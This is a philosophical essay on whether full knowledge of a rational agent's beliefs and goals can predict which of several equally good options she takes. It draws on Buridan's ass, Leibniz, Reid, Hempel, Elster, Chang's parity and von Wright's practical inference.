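# Predicting an agent that chooses among equally good options

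## Equally good options and what it means to know a mind

People often predict what someone will do from what she believes and wants, but this method gives an incomplete answer when several actions would serve her goals equally well. For example, suppose a walker in a city whose streets form a square grid has to reach a corner four blocks east and four blocks north. She wants to walk no further than she must and doesn't otherwise care which route she takes. Every shortest route consists of four one-block moves east and four north, in some order. Choosing which four of the eight moves go east determines the route, so there are (8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70 shortest routes. A friend who knows her destination and her wishes can predict that she will reach the corner by one of these 70 routes, but not which one.

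*Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) spells out the expectation that anyone who knows a rational agent's preferences and circumstances, and knows that neither will change, should be able to predict the agent's decision. A choice between equally good options upsets this expectation. The puzzle is old. Al-Ghazali described a hungry man between two equally tempting dates, and a later tradition attached Jean Buridan's name to a donkey between two equal piles of hay. The claim at issue is that even someone with full knowledge of such an agent's mind could predict only that it will take one of the equally good options. Whether that is true depends on what "equally good" means and what "full knowledge of its mind" includes.

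### Preference, indifference and the maximal set

Decision theorists usually start from a single relation, "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers A to B if she holds A to be at least as good as B but doesn't hold B to be at least as good as A. She is indifferent if she holds each to be at least as good as the other. An entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the everyday equivalents of strict preference and indifference as "better" and "equal in value to". If the agent holds neither option to be at least as good as the other, she has no ranking of the two, which is different from indifference but easy to confuse with it.

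*Optimization and Beyond* (2024) follows the economist Amartya Sen in calling an option maximal if no other available option is strictly better. An option is best, or optimal, if it is at least as good as every other. The maximal set is the set of all maximal options. For the walker, it consists of the 70 shortest routes, because any detour adds at least two blocks, one away from her destination and one to make up for it. Each of the 70 is also a best option. When some options are unranked, however, an option can be maximal without being best. A person who cannot rank two job offers against each other, and who has no third offer, has two maximal options and no best one.

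Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that the weaker notion matters because people may have to act before they have finished judging. A finite set of options always has a maximal member so long as the agent's preferences do not run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. So a predictor can nearly always work out a maximal set, though that set may have one member or 70.

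A tie is a situation in which two or more options are equally good for the agent and no other option is better. The tied options can differ. One of the walker's routes passes a bakery and another passes a car park, and they tie because she does not care about either. Pettigrew, reviewing *Normal Rationality*, a collection of essays by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, highlights her explanation of why ties are so common even if identical options are not. She explains that people often know of differences that do not matter to them, and are often unaware of differences that would.

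### Near ties, incomparability and parity

In a near tie, the best options differ very little in value or in what it takes to get them. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, uses an example to distinguish this from an exact tie. A man may take one ten-dollar note from several on a footstool. He thinks each is equally likely to be genuine, and he can reach all of them with equal ease, so they tie. If the same notes are laid out in a line with the man at one end, reaching further takes slightly more effort, and he strictly prefers the nearest note, however small the difference in effort. Someone who knows about this difference, and knows that the man minds it, can predict which note he will take if he acts on his preference.

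Options are tied when the agent values them equally, even if they differ in ways that can be measured. Suppose one of the walker's 70 routes is two metres shorter than the rest because a kerb cuts a corner. If she knows this and cares about two metres, her friend can predict her route exactly. If she doesn't care, the routes are still tied. Weatherson adds that deciding itself takes effort, so a sensible shopper will ignore some small risks and differences.

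Other options are hard to rank because they are good in different ways. The philosopher Joseph Raz compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, yet they don't seem exactly equal. The standard way to check whether options are equal is the small-improvement test, which Ruth Chang (2017) illustrates with desserts in *Hard Choices*. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding a dollop of cream makes the pie tastier to her, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet.

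So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty to her. She prefers the pie with cream to the plain pie, so she would also have to prefer it to anything exactly as tasty as the plain pie, but she doesn't prefer it to the sorbet. In general, if a slight bonus to one option does not make the agent prefer it, the two options were not equally good. The bonus has to be large enough for the agent to notice, so Chang tells anyone in doubt to add a second dollop of cream.

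As first described, the walker passes the test. If someone offers her a coin for going four blocks east and then four north, she will take that route, since she had no other reason to prefer any of the 70. But if she cared about scenery and had to choose between a route along the river and one past the cathedral, she might prefer neither, and a coin for taking the cathedral route might leave her just as undecided.

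What the test shows beyond the absence of a tie is in dispute. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in *Incommensurable Values*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, survey the replies:

- Two options are incomparable if no positive relation of value holds between them: neither is better, they are not equal, and nothing else links them on that scale. Many philosophers used the test to argue that such cases exist.
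- Others answer that one option really is better, or that the two really are equal, and the agent lacks the knowledge to tell. Chang finds this implausible for tastes, since the person eating has authority over what tastes better to her.
- A third group blames vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the test cannot tell these from incomparability.

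Chang's own answer is that the sorbet and the pie are "on a par". Parity, on her account, is a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equal. The difference between the sorbet and the pie has some size, unlike the difference between the sorbet and itself, but it favours neither. To argue that such things are comparable at all, Chang uses Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang thinks a small difference of one kind cannot turn comparability into incomparability, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics have attacked the argument, and anyone who accepts the vagueness reply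 will see no need for a fourth relation.

A predictor can stay out of most of this quarrel. If A and B are the only options, his position is as follows.

| How A and B stand for the agent | What her preferences imply | After a slight bonus to A |
|---|---|---|
| Near tie, B a little better | She takes B | She may now prefer A |
| Tie | She takes A or B | She takes A |
| Incomparability or parity | She takes A or B | She may still take either |

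An exact tie is easier to remove as an obstacle to prediction than incomparability or parity, because any bonus that the agent notices and wants will break the tie, while the other two can survive it. Some writers, including Derek Parfit, call incomparable options or options on a par "roughly equal", but the phrase can also mean a near tie, in which the options differ slightly in value.

### Picking and choosing

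A host offers a guest one sweet from a bowl of sweets that look identical, and the guest would rather have one than none. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, uses this case to explain a distinction that she and Sidney Morgenbesser had introduced in 1977. In their narrow sense, choosing an option means taking it because one prefers it to the others, while picking means taking it without such a preference. The guest chooses to have a sweet but picks which one. Likewise, the walker chooses to take a shortest route but picks which one.

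Picking can concern serious things, because Ullmann-Margalit insists that balanced reasons define it, however much depends on the outcome. She also quotes Leibniz, who denied that anyone can choose between absolutely indifferent things, and the claim that people can pick at all needs its own argument. Chang reserves "picking" for exact ties and says that people "plump" for one of two incomparable options. Here "picking" covers both, because in either case the agent acts without preferring what she takes. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from tossing a coin.

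An onlooker cannot easily tell picking from choosing. Suppose the friend sees the walker set off east every morning for a month. The walker may prefer the eastern street, or she may have fallen into a habit, like the shopper in Pettigrew's review who always takes the left-hand can of soup to avoid dithering in front of the shelf. It would be a mistake to infer that this shopper prefers left-hand cans, because she adopted the rule out of indifference. A record of single choices lists only the option taken on each occasion, so a tie leaves the same kind of entry as a preference.

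Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, avoided the problem by letting people tick more than one option. The analysis covered 138 participants, who each saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs of gift cards, every pair worth £20. One menu later counted for real. Participants who had ticked every option on it received one at random, which made ticking everything risky for anyone with a preference. Those who had ticked only some could take a pair they had ticked and keep their full cash payment, but lost part of the cash if they switched to an unticked pair. On menus of two, people ticked both about 16% of the time. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to a consistent ranking, and for 83% of those participants the best-fitting ranking contained at least one indifference.

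That is fair evidence that ties are common among consumer goods, though the figure could be too low or too high. An indifferent participant lost nothing by ticking a single pair, so some ties will have gone unrecorded. The incentives also rest on the assumption that participants can rank everything on the menu. A participant who found two pairs incomparable could have ticked both, so some recorded ties may not reflect indifference.

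### Three readings of "full knowledge of its mind"

The friend in the opening example knew the walker's destination and her wishes. Suppose he now knows all her beliefs, goals, preferences and intentions, and nothing else about her (reason-level knowledge). On this reading the claim is plausible, because her beliefs and desires support each of the 70 routes equally and so give the friend no reason to expect one rather than another. The claim applies only to an agent who has not settled the matter in advance. If she has already resolved to go by the station, or has deliberately adopted the rule "east first", the friend knows that intention, and the tie no longer prevents him from predicting her route.

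Most people would count more than this as part of a mind. The walker also has moods, habits she never chose, and perhaps a slight unconscious pull towards the sunny side of the street. If the friend knows these too, the claim becomes doubtful. If she has a strong enough habit of turning left at red lights, he could predict her exact route from the timing of the lights, though a faint leaning would only improve his odds. We would need experiments to find out how accurately such knowledge predicts real people's choices.

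Philosophers disagree about whether an agent moved by such influences is still picking. Stone holds that when reasons don't single out an option, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Jon Elster likewise suggested that some neutral feature, such as what catches the eye, may lead a person to one option. Champagne objects that adding such a cause turns picking back into choosing. The objection fails under the definitions used here, because "picking" means taking an option without preferring it, and sunlight on the eastern pavement may cause the walker to go that way without her preferring to. Champagne more plausibly complains that philosophers sometimes assume a hidden influence merely because they dislike the idea of an undecided case.

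The widest reading includes the complete physical state, meaning every physical fact about the walker's brain, body and surroundings. Her surroundings matter because a passing cyclist can make her turn north a block early. If physics is deterministic, the laws of nature and the complete state at one time allow only one later course of events, so exactly one of the 70 routes follows and the claim is false in principle. If physics is not deterministic, even the complete state may leave several routes open. One could reasonably object that knowing a list of particles is not knowing a mind. The verdict on reason-level knowledge holds either way, because two walkers could share every belief and goal, differ in the state of a few nerve cells, and take different routes.

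"In principle" needs care, because determinism and predictability are different. Determinism is a claim about the world that could be true even if no one existed to make predictions, whereas predictability depends on a particular predictor's information, instruments and time. A double pendulum obeys deterministic equations in classical mechanics, yet a tiny error in measuring its starting position grows until the forecast of its swing is useless. Processes that aren't deterministic can also be predictable in some respects. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing fixes when a given radium atom will decay, but physicists can predict with great accuracy that about half of a lump of radium-226 will decay in 1,600 years. Similarly, the walker's friend can be confident of her destination without any view on whether physics is deterministic, and learning that it is would not help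 him predict her route.

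## Why beliefs and goals fix a set of actions but not one action

Suppose roadworks have closed all but three of the walker's shortest routes. Call the remaining three a, b and c. Her friend has reason-level knowledge of her, so he can argue as follows:

1. She wants to reach the corner, and she thinks it worth the walk.
2. She knows that a, b and c would each take her there at the same cost.
3. She knows that nothing else would take her there as cheaply.
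4. She cares about no other difference between her options.
5. She is rational, in the modest sense that she never takes one option while believing that a better one is open to her.
6. She is able to act, and nothing interrupts her.
7. So she will take a or b or c.

The friend needs all six premises. Without the first she might stay at home, and without the fourth she might take a longer route for the view.

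He cannot replace the conclusion with "she will take a". She could have exactly the same beliefs and wishes on three mornings and take a on the first, b on the second, and c on the third. All six premises would be true each morning, but "she will take a" would be false on two of them, and a valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. More facts of the same kind won't help him. He may learn that she believes b passes a bakery, but that belief affects her ranking only if she cares about bakeries, and by premise 4 she doesn't.

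The predictor could get a single prediction by adding the premise that a rational person with tied options takes the first in alphabetical order. But there is no reason to accept this premise, because a walker who ignored the alphabet would get everything she wanted just as easily.

She must take one of the three, in whatever sense of "must" applies, but it doesn't follow that there is a particular one she must take. Similarly, some ticket has to win a raffle, but it doesn't have to be any particular ticket.

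### Needs and the things that meet them

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel found the same gap in functional explanations. Biologists and anthropologists often use these to explain why something is present by what it does for the whole it belongs to. Hempel's 1959 essay on the logic of functional analysis starts with the heartbeat, whose function is to circulate the blood. A functional explanation of the heartbeat would have three premises: the animal is in working order, it can be in working order only if its blood circulates, and a beating heart would circulate its blood. The conclusion would be that the animal has a beating heart.

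The last step fails because something else, such as a mechanical pump, might circulate the blood. Hempel called the different things that could meet the same need functional equivalents. The premises imply only that the animal has something that circulates its blood. To conclude that it has a heart, we would have to add that nothing else could circulate the blood, but a premise like that is hard to establish and often false.

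The friend's argument has the same form, with the walker's goal in place of the need and her three routes in place of the equivalents. But the friend reasons forwards from a goal the walker has in mind, whereas Hempel reasons backwards from the fact that the animal is in working order, and the animal need not have any idea of what its body requires. Cummins also rejects Hempel's assumption that biologists who say what the heart is for are trying to explain why it is there. If he is right, biologists may have less use for this form of argument than Hempel supposed, but it still has the same logical fault.

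In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, Hempel returns to the point with an example from Freud. One September, Freud found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct date on a sheet of notes. He had few patients, and one had written to say that she would arrive on 20 October. Freud explained the slip as a wish that she were there already. Hempel grants, for the sake of argument, a general law that a slip made under a strong wish will express that wish. He even grants that Freud was bound to make a slip. These assumptions still imply only that Freud would make some slip that expressed the wish. He could, for example, have written the patient's name in place of someone else's.

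Hempel calls this a partial explanation, and he complains that such accounts seem to explain more than they do. How partial it is depends on how much wider the explained class is than the event, and on what one set out to explain. Hempel describes a copper rod that is heated and stretched at the same time. Either the heat or the stress is enough to explain why the rod grew longer, but neither alone explains why it grew by the amount it did. Similarly, the walker's reasons completely explain why she took a shortest route but only partly explain why she took route a.

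Deriving a list of possibilities that includes an outcome is not enough to partly explain that outcome, as Hempel points out in a footnote. Anyone who can explain why a thing is F can also derive that it is "F or G", whatever G may be. If that counted as partly explaining why it is G, the friend could partly explain the walker's flying to Peru, since his premises imply that she will take a or b or c or fly to Peru. His list of a, b and c is useful because it is the shortest one his premises support.

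### Weak predictions and wrong ones

Elster's *When Rationality Fails* (2012) distinguishes two ways a theory can fail to explain. A theory is indeterminate to the extent that it gives no unique prediction, and inadequate if its predictions turn out false. Elster thinks inadequacy is much more serious. An inadequate theory needs repair or replacement, while an indeterminate one can still explain something if it rules out at least one thing that might have happened. Someone who wants a unique prediction from an indeterminate theory has to supplement it with other considerations.

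The friend's theory of the walker doesn't determine which route she will take, but it rules out most walks. With all the streets open, and counting walks that double back, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to make eight one-block moves, and only 70 of them end at her corner. He has no reason to revise his theory if she takes any of those 70. But if she walks ten blocks when she could have walked eight, at least one of his premises was false. Perhaps she didn't know the streets, or wanted exercise.

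Elster also stresses that rational-choice theory is primarily a theory of how people should act, and predicts behaviour only by assuming that they act as they should. So when the theory doesn't single out one action as best, it can't predict which action a person will take. A decision theorist could tell the walker only that any of the three routes will do.

In *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, Elster sets aside cases with several optimal options as "mostly trivial" and turns to cases with none. Someone may be unable to rank the outcomes, the evidence may not settle what she should believe, or she may be unable to work out how much evidence to collect. Elster is right about ties from an adviser's point of view, because a person who takes any of several best options cannot go wrong. Ties matter more to a predictor, because a tie can leave him with 70 possibilities. But a predictor with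 reason-level knowledge avoids some of Elster's harder cases. The friend already knows what the walker believes, so he doesn't have to work out what she ought to believe on her evidence.

### Why this one rather than that one?

The answer to "Why did she take a?" depends on which alternative the speaker has in mind. If the alternative is staying at home, the answer is that she wanted to reach the corner. If it is a detour along the canal, the answer is that the detour is longer. Her beliefs and goals provide both answers. But they don't explain why she took a rather than b, because every reason she had for taking a was an equally good reason for taking b.

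She still took a for a reason. According to Elster, explaining an action as rational requires showing that the agent did it because it was rational, not by accident. Her walk along a meets this requirement, since she took it as one of the best ways to get where she was going. But the same explanation would have been just as true of b had she taken that instead, so it doesn't explain why she took a rather than b.

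Something she didn't count in favour of a may still explain why she went by a rather than b. Perhaps she was already looking down that street when she set off.

Some philosophers have thought that a rational agent, or any agent, needs a reason to choose option a over option b before she can choose a. If they are right, ties either never occur or leave the agent unable to choose, and the friend's list of three is a mistake.

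### The dates and the donkey

Greek writers had used the image of someone held motionless between equal attractions, but only as an analogy for balanced physical forces. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, applied it to the will. He was defending the view that God created the world at a particular moment, against philosophers who said that nothing could lead a will to choose one of two identical moments. He described a man who badly wants to eat two similar dates but can take only one. Al-Ghazali wrote that the man will surely take one of them, through a quality "the nature of which is to differentiate between two similar things".

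Averroes replied later in the twelfth century that the man does not prefer either date. His will determines whether he takes a date or goes without, and because the dates are perfectly good substitutes for each other, he is satisfied with whichever one he gets. This explains well why he takes a date rather than none, but not why he takes that particular one. Al-Ghazali doesn't explain this either. He credits the man with a power to tell similar things apart, but an observer who knew all about this power could predict only that the man would take a date, not which one.

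Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher in Paris, taught that a person choosing between courses of action must choose the greater good unless ignorance or some impediment prevents it. Equal goods are an awkward case for that doctrine, which may be why tradition later gave him the example of a donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. Nobody has found the donkey in his discussions of the will. Strickland (2005), in *God's problem of multiple choice*, credits him with a version much closer to the walker's situation, in which two roads of equal length lead to the same destination.

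Spinoza accepted the unwelcome conclusion that a man in perfect equilibrium, aware of nothing but his hunger and thirst and of food and drink at equal distances, would die. He said he did not know whether such a man would be a man or an ass, just as he did not know what to think of children, fools and madmen.

Leibniz also accepted that the ass would starve if the case were possible, but he thought the principle of sufficient reason ruled it out. According to this principle, nothing happens without a reason why it happens as it does and not otherwise. Isaac Watts, who believed that a will can select one of two perfectly equal things, set out the argument as an objection to his own view. If the things are equal in every respect, there is no sufficient reason to select either, so the will cannot move, just as a balance with equal weights in its pans cannot. Leibniz applied the principle to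 God too. As Strickland explains, he held that there must be a single best possible world, since otherwise God would not have decided to create any.

Leibniz argued that people and donkeys never get stuck because they are never really in balance. A plane through the middle of the donkey would not divide the universe into matching halves, and some of the countless differences between the two sides, inside the animal and outside it, will incline it one way. Many of these differences reach us as perceptions too small to notice.

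Options that differ can still be equally good for the agent, so a tie doesn't require a perfectly symmetrical universe. Leibniz is very probably right that the universe has no such symmetry.

### Reid's shillings

Thomas Reid, in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788), answered Leibniz with an everyday example. A man has to pay one shilling and owns two hundred, all worth the same to him and to the person he is paying. He pays without difficulty, and Reid thought it ridiculous to suppose that he couldn't. Reid said that he himself did many trifling things every day for which he could find no motive, even when he looked carefully.

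Reid replied to the suggestion that an unnoticed motive was at work by saying that nobody had produced any evidence for it, and that an argument which never entered his thoughts cannot have convinced him. On the second point, Reid is right that a consideration the man has never taken in is not one of his reasons for handing over that shilling. But something he has never taken in, such as the way the coins lie in his purse, may still cause his hand to go to that shilling. Leibniz failed to separate reasons from causes when he called the balance of small perceptions a prevailing reason. Reid's second reply counts against the claim that this balance is a reason, but it doesn't show that the balance has no effect on which coin the man picks.

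Reid went further. He argued that if anyone has ever acted in this way, then motives are not the only causes of what people do, and the power to act without a motive might also join with a weaker motive and overcome a stronger one. He compared motives to lawyers pleading before a judge. The judge gives the verdict, so a win does not prove that the winning lawyer was the more powerful speaker. Reid is right that motives are not the only causes of action, if "motives" means reasons. His claim about overcoming a stronger motive needs a separate argument, because a man's ability to take any one of two hundred equal shillings does not show that he can take a worse thing in place of a better one.

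### Leaving it to chance

The belief that ties paralyse an agent assumes that a rational agent may take an option only if she has a reason to take it over every alternative. Strickland shows what is wrong with this standard, though he draws a different conclusion. If a hungry animal has two equally good ways to eat, a and b, the standard forbids it to take either, because it has no reason to take one over the other. The standard also forbids it to do nothing, because it would then starve, an outcome it has already rejected. So the standard forbids everything the animal could do. The weaker standard in premise 5 requires only that nothing better be available, and each of the tied options meets it.

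Strickland keeps the demanding standard for ordinary cases but looks for a way around it when options are tied. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's idea of an auxiliary motive, which lets the agent act without changing the balance of reasons. Neurath's purest example was drawing lots. The agent decides only to accept the result, so she doesn't prefer one option without a reason.

Nicholas Rescher had reached a similar view in *Choice without Preference* (1959–60), a history of the problem. He argued that a man with two identical dates has three options. He can take neither and get nothing. He can use a procedure that favours one of them, but he has no grounds for favouring it. Or he can select at random and get a date without favouring either. Rescher concluded that random selection is the only reasonable procedure when preferences are symmetrical.

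Strickland objects that this argument depends on there being a reward. If a gunman asks his victim whether to shoot him in the left temple or the right, and won't fire until he gets an answer, the two options are equal but the victim should refuse to answer. The objection shows that Rescher's table doesn't cover every pair of equal options, but it weakens his advice about the dates less. On the definitions used here, the victim doesn't face a tie, because refusing to answer is better than either reply.

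A more serious difficulty is that a coin doesn't get rid of picking, because someone has to decide before the toss which option goes with heads. Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, points out that a second lottery can't be the general solution, since it would need its own assignment, and so on, so at some stage a person just has to pick. The philosopher Eugene Chislenko uses the same regress to object to the coin, asking why, if we need some other method for the preliminary decisions, we don't just use that method on the original tie.

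Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, answers that tossing a coin has its own advantage, because it makes people feel less responsible for a bad result and so less regretful. His example is a person who remembers that she liked one of two restaurants but has forgotten which. If the good one is worth 10 to her and the other 5, each has an expected value of (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 before she allows for regret. If she can expect less regret after a toss than after picking for herself, tossing is her best option. This could be true even if she is 51% sure that restaurant A was the good one. Before regret, going to A is then worth 7.55 and tossing 7.5, so tossing is best if it lowers her expected regret by more than 0.05 and going to B is no better.

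The reply answers the regress objection, because if the coin's purpose is to soften regret, it doesn't matter that she had to pick which side stands for which restaurant. It is less clear how often a coin does soften regret, since Shao infers this from general research on regret and responsibility and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Rescher's stronger claim, that random selection is the only reasonable procedure, looks mistaken for people who wouldn't regret taking either date, because they can simply take one.

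A coin also helps the predictor very little. Suppose the walker hates regret and her friend knows it. He may then be able to predict that she will toss a coin, which is a choice in the narrow sense, since she prefers tossing to not tossing. But he still can't say which route she will take, and now he also doesn't know which route she will assign to heads.

### Picking as an everyday matter

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's *Picking and Choosing* (1977) argues that people can usually take one of several equally good options without tossing a coin. Its standard case is a shopper who wants a tin of soup and takes one from a row on a supermarket shelf. Shoppers plainly do this, and they plainly have no preference between most of the tins, so they must be able to take one without preferring it. This is essentially Reid's argument about shillings. In a later summary, Ullmann-Margalit describes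 such cases as pervasive, especially in commercial societies, which would be much harder to live in if people insisted on choosing every time.

The second step can be challenged because some apparent ties are only near ties. A tin at the front of a shelf is easier to reach than the one behind it, and firms pay to have their goods placed where shoppers will see them. But it is hard to believe that all apparent ties are like this, because two tins side by side at the front can be equally easy to reach, and the gift-card experiment described earlier suggests that real indifference is common.

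The two philosophers went further and suggested that our basic values, if we select them at all, can only be picked. This claim is much more controversial, and the case for everyday picking does not depend on it.

In some decisions, however, it seems wrong to pick an option arbitrarily, even though weighing the reasons for each option doesn't settle which to take. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) examines these hard cases. The choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist could be an example. Most explanations of hard cases appeal to how the options compare in value. The article argues that there can also be a reason to choose rather than pick, and that this reason may belong to the choice itself and not to either option.

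If that is right, the friend of someone torn between careers in law and music can expect her not to choose arbitrarily. He might foresee that she will take longer to decide or ask people for advice. But a reason to choose between the two careers doesn't favor either one, so he can't rule out either unless her further thinking changes what she values and he can foresee how.

### Hidden causes and the agent's reasons

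Champagne thinks that many writers on these cases are protecting an assumption he calls univocity, which is that deliberation must favour one option and exclude the rest. He thinks they fill any gap in the agent's reasons with whatever will restore a single answer.

One response is that the options are never really equal and the agent has overlooked a difference. Two soup tins will differ slightly in weight, and perhaps a fully informed shopper would want the heavier one. Champagne replies that an observer who tells the shopper this has changed the situation he was supposed to explain. Agents always act on partial information, and this strategy gives no rule for when to stop collecting more. Champagne is interested in the shopper who knows as much about the tins as she cares to know and is still indifferent. That seems right, and it fits the friend's argument, which depends on what the walker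 believes and wants now.

Another way is to merge the equally good options. Champagne quotes Elster's suggestion that a man who likes a red and a blue umbrella equally, and prefers both to a raincoat, has a determinate choice if we count the two as "an umbrella". Champagne asks why we should merge the two umbrellas but not merge umbrellas and raincoats as things that keep off the rain. The man's preferences give a principled reason, since the two umbrellas form his maximal set and the raincoat is outside it because he likes it less. Champagne's other objection is harder to answer. The man can see that the umbrellas differ in colour, and a prediction that he will take an umbrella does not specify which colour. Elster (1988), in *The Nature and Scope of Rational-Choice Explanation*, says that the theory is limited in its power to yield unique deductions because more than one choice may be optimal,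 and merging the options does not remove that limit.

Champagne mainly objects to assuming a hidden influence whenever an agent's reasons don't settle a choice. He accepts that unconscious influences exist and that experiments have detected some. But he points out that these influences might also balance, with one drawing the agent left exactly as strongly as another draws her right.

These are fair criticisms of anyone who claims to know, without looking, what tipped the walker towards route a, but they don't show that nothing did. More importantly, a hidden cause would not make possible the unique prediction that Champagne thinks defenders of such causes want. Sunlight on the pavement may have drawn her to route a, but someone who knew only her reasons still could not have predicted which route she would take. One can therefore believe both that every act of picking has a complete cause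 and that an agent's reasons often leave several actions open.

Elster tells an old story about Darius that separates what helps predict an outcome from what justifies it. Darius and his rivals for the Persian throne agreed to give it to the man whose horse neighed first when they met at a certain place on a certain day. Darius had arranged for his horse to be with a mare there beforehand. As far as his rivals knew, any horse might neigh first, and nothing in their agreement favoured his. Anyone who knew about the mare could have forecast the winner much better than they could, but the mare was no reason why Darius should rule.

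Champagne prefers to add a third item, the will, to the agent's preferences and her indifference, and to allow that some of her actions cause themselves. He thinks this is at least as plausible as a hidden influence, and closer to how picking feels. That feeling is weak evidence, because people wouldn't feel an influence below awareness. Described this way, the will is also no more useful to a predictor than al-Ghazali's quality was, because it may explain why the walker doesn't stay at the kerb but not why she goes by a.

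It can be hard to tell whether an influence is merely a cause or is also one of the agent's reasons. Suppose the friend points out to the walker that she always drifts towards the sunny side. If she says that she had never noticed and would be just as happy in the shade, then the sunlight was a tie-breaker and his list of three routes was correct. But if she realises that she likes the sun and would walk a little further to be in it, then he had left out one of her preferences and the routes were never tied.

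## Necessity that comes from goals and necessity that comes from laws

The walker's goal requires her to take one of the shortest routes, and something like sunlight on the pavement may cause her to take a particular one. People are tempted to say that she "must" in both cases, but the word means something different in each. Suppose she lives across a river from the city centre, and a friend there says that she must cross the river to get home. He means that she can't get home without crossing it. She could sleep in a hotel instead without breaking any law of physics, whereas if she stepped off the bank, gravity would pull her down. A "must" that does not rest on a law of nature can be called "non-nomic necessity" ("nomic" comes from the Greek word for law). This is a description, not an established term, and it also fits the "must" in the rules of chess.

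The friend might mean that crossing is a necessary means of getting home, because nobody on this side can get there without crossing. That is a fact about the river, but it is true partly because laws of nature stop people from walking on water, so this "must" is partly nomic. Or he might mean that her goal requires her to cross. If she intends to get home and believes she can't without crossing, she is irrational unless she sets about crossing or gives up her plan. This requirement depends on her intention and her belief, whatever the river is like.

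On a night when she plans to stay in the city, taking the bridge is still a necessary means of getting home, but her goals don't require her to take it. If a ferry started running yesterday and she hasn't heard about it, the bridge is no longer a necessary means, but her goal of getting home still requires her to take it as long as she thinks it's the only way. To predict that she will head for the bridge, the friend has to know how she thinks she can cross the river, rather than whether a ferry is running.

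A requirement of this kind doesn't make her act. In *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, Small (2022) credits the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe with the point that logic can't force people to believe what follows from their beliefs, or to take the means they think necessary to their ends. So the friend needs something more to infer "she will cross" from "her goal requires her to cross".

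### Von Wright's practical inference

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed such a link in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). He called it practical inference, or the practical syllogism. Raatikainen gives its basic form, which von Wright later refined. Applied to the walker, it goes like this:

1. She intends to get home.
2. She thinks she can't get home unless she crosses the bridge.
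3. So she sets about crossing the bridge.

The conclusion is only that she sets about crossing, because a locked gate might still stop her.

Von Wright offered this pattern as an alternative to the covering-law model, Hempel's view that scientists explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the particular circumstances. In *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972), he claimed that practical inference plays a similar role in the human and social sciences to the one the covering-law model plays in the natural sciences, and concluded that the two groups of sciences explain things differently. The inference about the walker contains no law, since neither premise is about what people in general do.

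Without a law, though, the premises don't obviously guarantee the conclusion. Von Wright conceded that they don't if the friend is trying to predict what she will do. He imagined a man who intends to kill a tyrant but does nothing when the time comes, though he isn't paralysed and hasn't changed his plans. Von Wright thought it would be dogmatic to insist that this man can't have had the intention. So someone can have the intention and the belief and still not act.

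He held that the inference becomes conclusive only after the action, when somebody uses it to explain what the agent did. Once the walker is on the bridge, her friend may describe her as setting off for home rather than taking a stroll that happens to lead that way. The friend can't describe her that way without crediting her with the intention and the belief, so his description of the action and his explanation of it are either both right or both wrong.

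In *Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"*, Schumann thinks that von Wright conceded too much. Suppose the time has come for the man to kill the tyrant, and he has the skill, remembers his plan and faces no physical or psychological hindrance. If he still does nothing, we would take back our claim that he intended to do it. According to Schumann, this is how we use the word "intention". He adds that stating an intention commits us to acting on it when we can, and that someone who then does nothing was insincere.

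The dispute matters less to a real predictor than one might expect, because the forecast can turn out wrong whichever side is right. If von Wright is right, the friend can know as she leaves work that she intends to cross, but her intention doesn't guarantee that she will. If Schumann is right, her intention does guarantee that she will cross if she has the opportunity, but the friend can't be quite sure she has it until he sees whether she acts on it.

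### Malcolm and the hat on the roof

The philosopher Norman Malcolm had already defended a guarantee like Schumann's in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). He describes a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof. The explanation relies on the general principle that if a man wants his hat back and believes he has to climb a ladder to get it, he will climb one unless there are countervailing factors. Perhaps he can't find a ladder, is afraid of climbing, or suspects that someone will take the ladder away while he is up there. But if no such factor applies and he still doesn't climb, Malcolm says, then he doesn't want his hat back.

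Malcolm concludes that no experiment could refute the principle. He calls it a conceptual truth, which holds because of what "want" means, at least in the sense of aiming at something and not just wishing for it. He contrasts it with a law of neurophysiology, such as one stating that a person's right hand rises above his head whenever his brain is in a certain state. This law also needs exceptions, since the arm may be broken or tied down. But even after we exclude every such exception, we might still find that the hand doesn't rise, because the description of a brain state implies nothing about hands.

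The principle is secure, but it is less useful for prediction. Malcolm admits that there is no definite number of countervailing factors, so nobody can list them all. Some of them are also facts about the man's mind. For example, he may be about to climb when it strikes him that he will look ridiculous. It is also not always clear whether something counts as a countervailing factor. Malcolm imagines a lazy youth who says he wants to be a trapeze artist and believes that this takes daily exercise, but often skips it. His laziness may be interfering with a real goal, or it may show that he doesn't have the goal. Malcolm thinks some cases like this may have no right answer.

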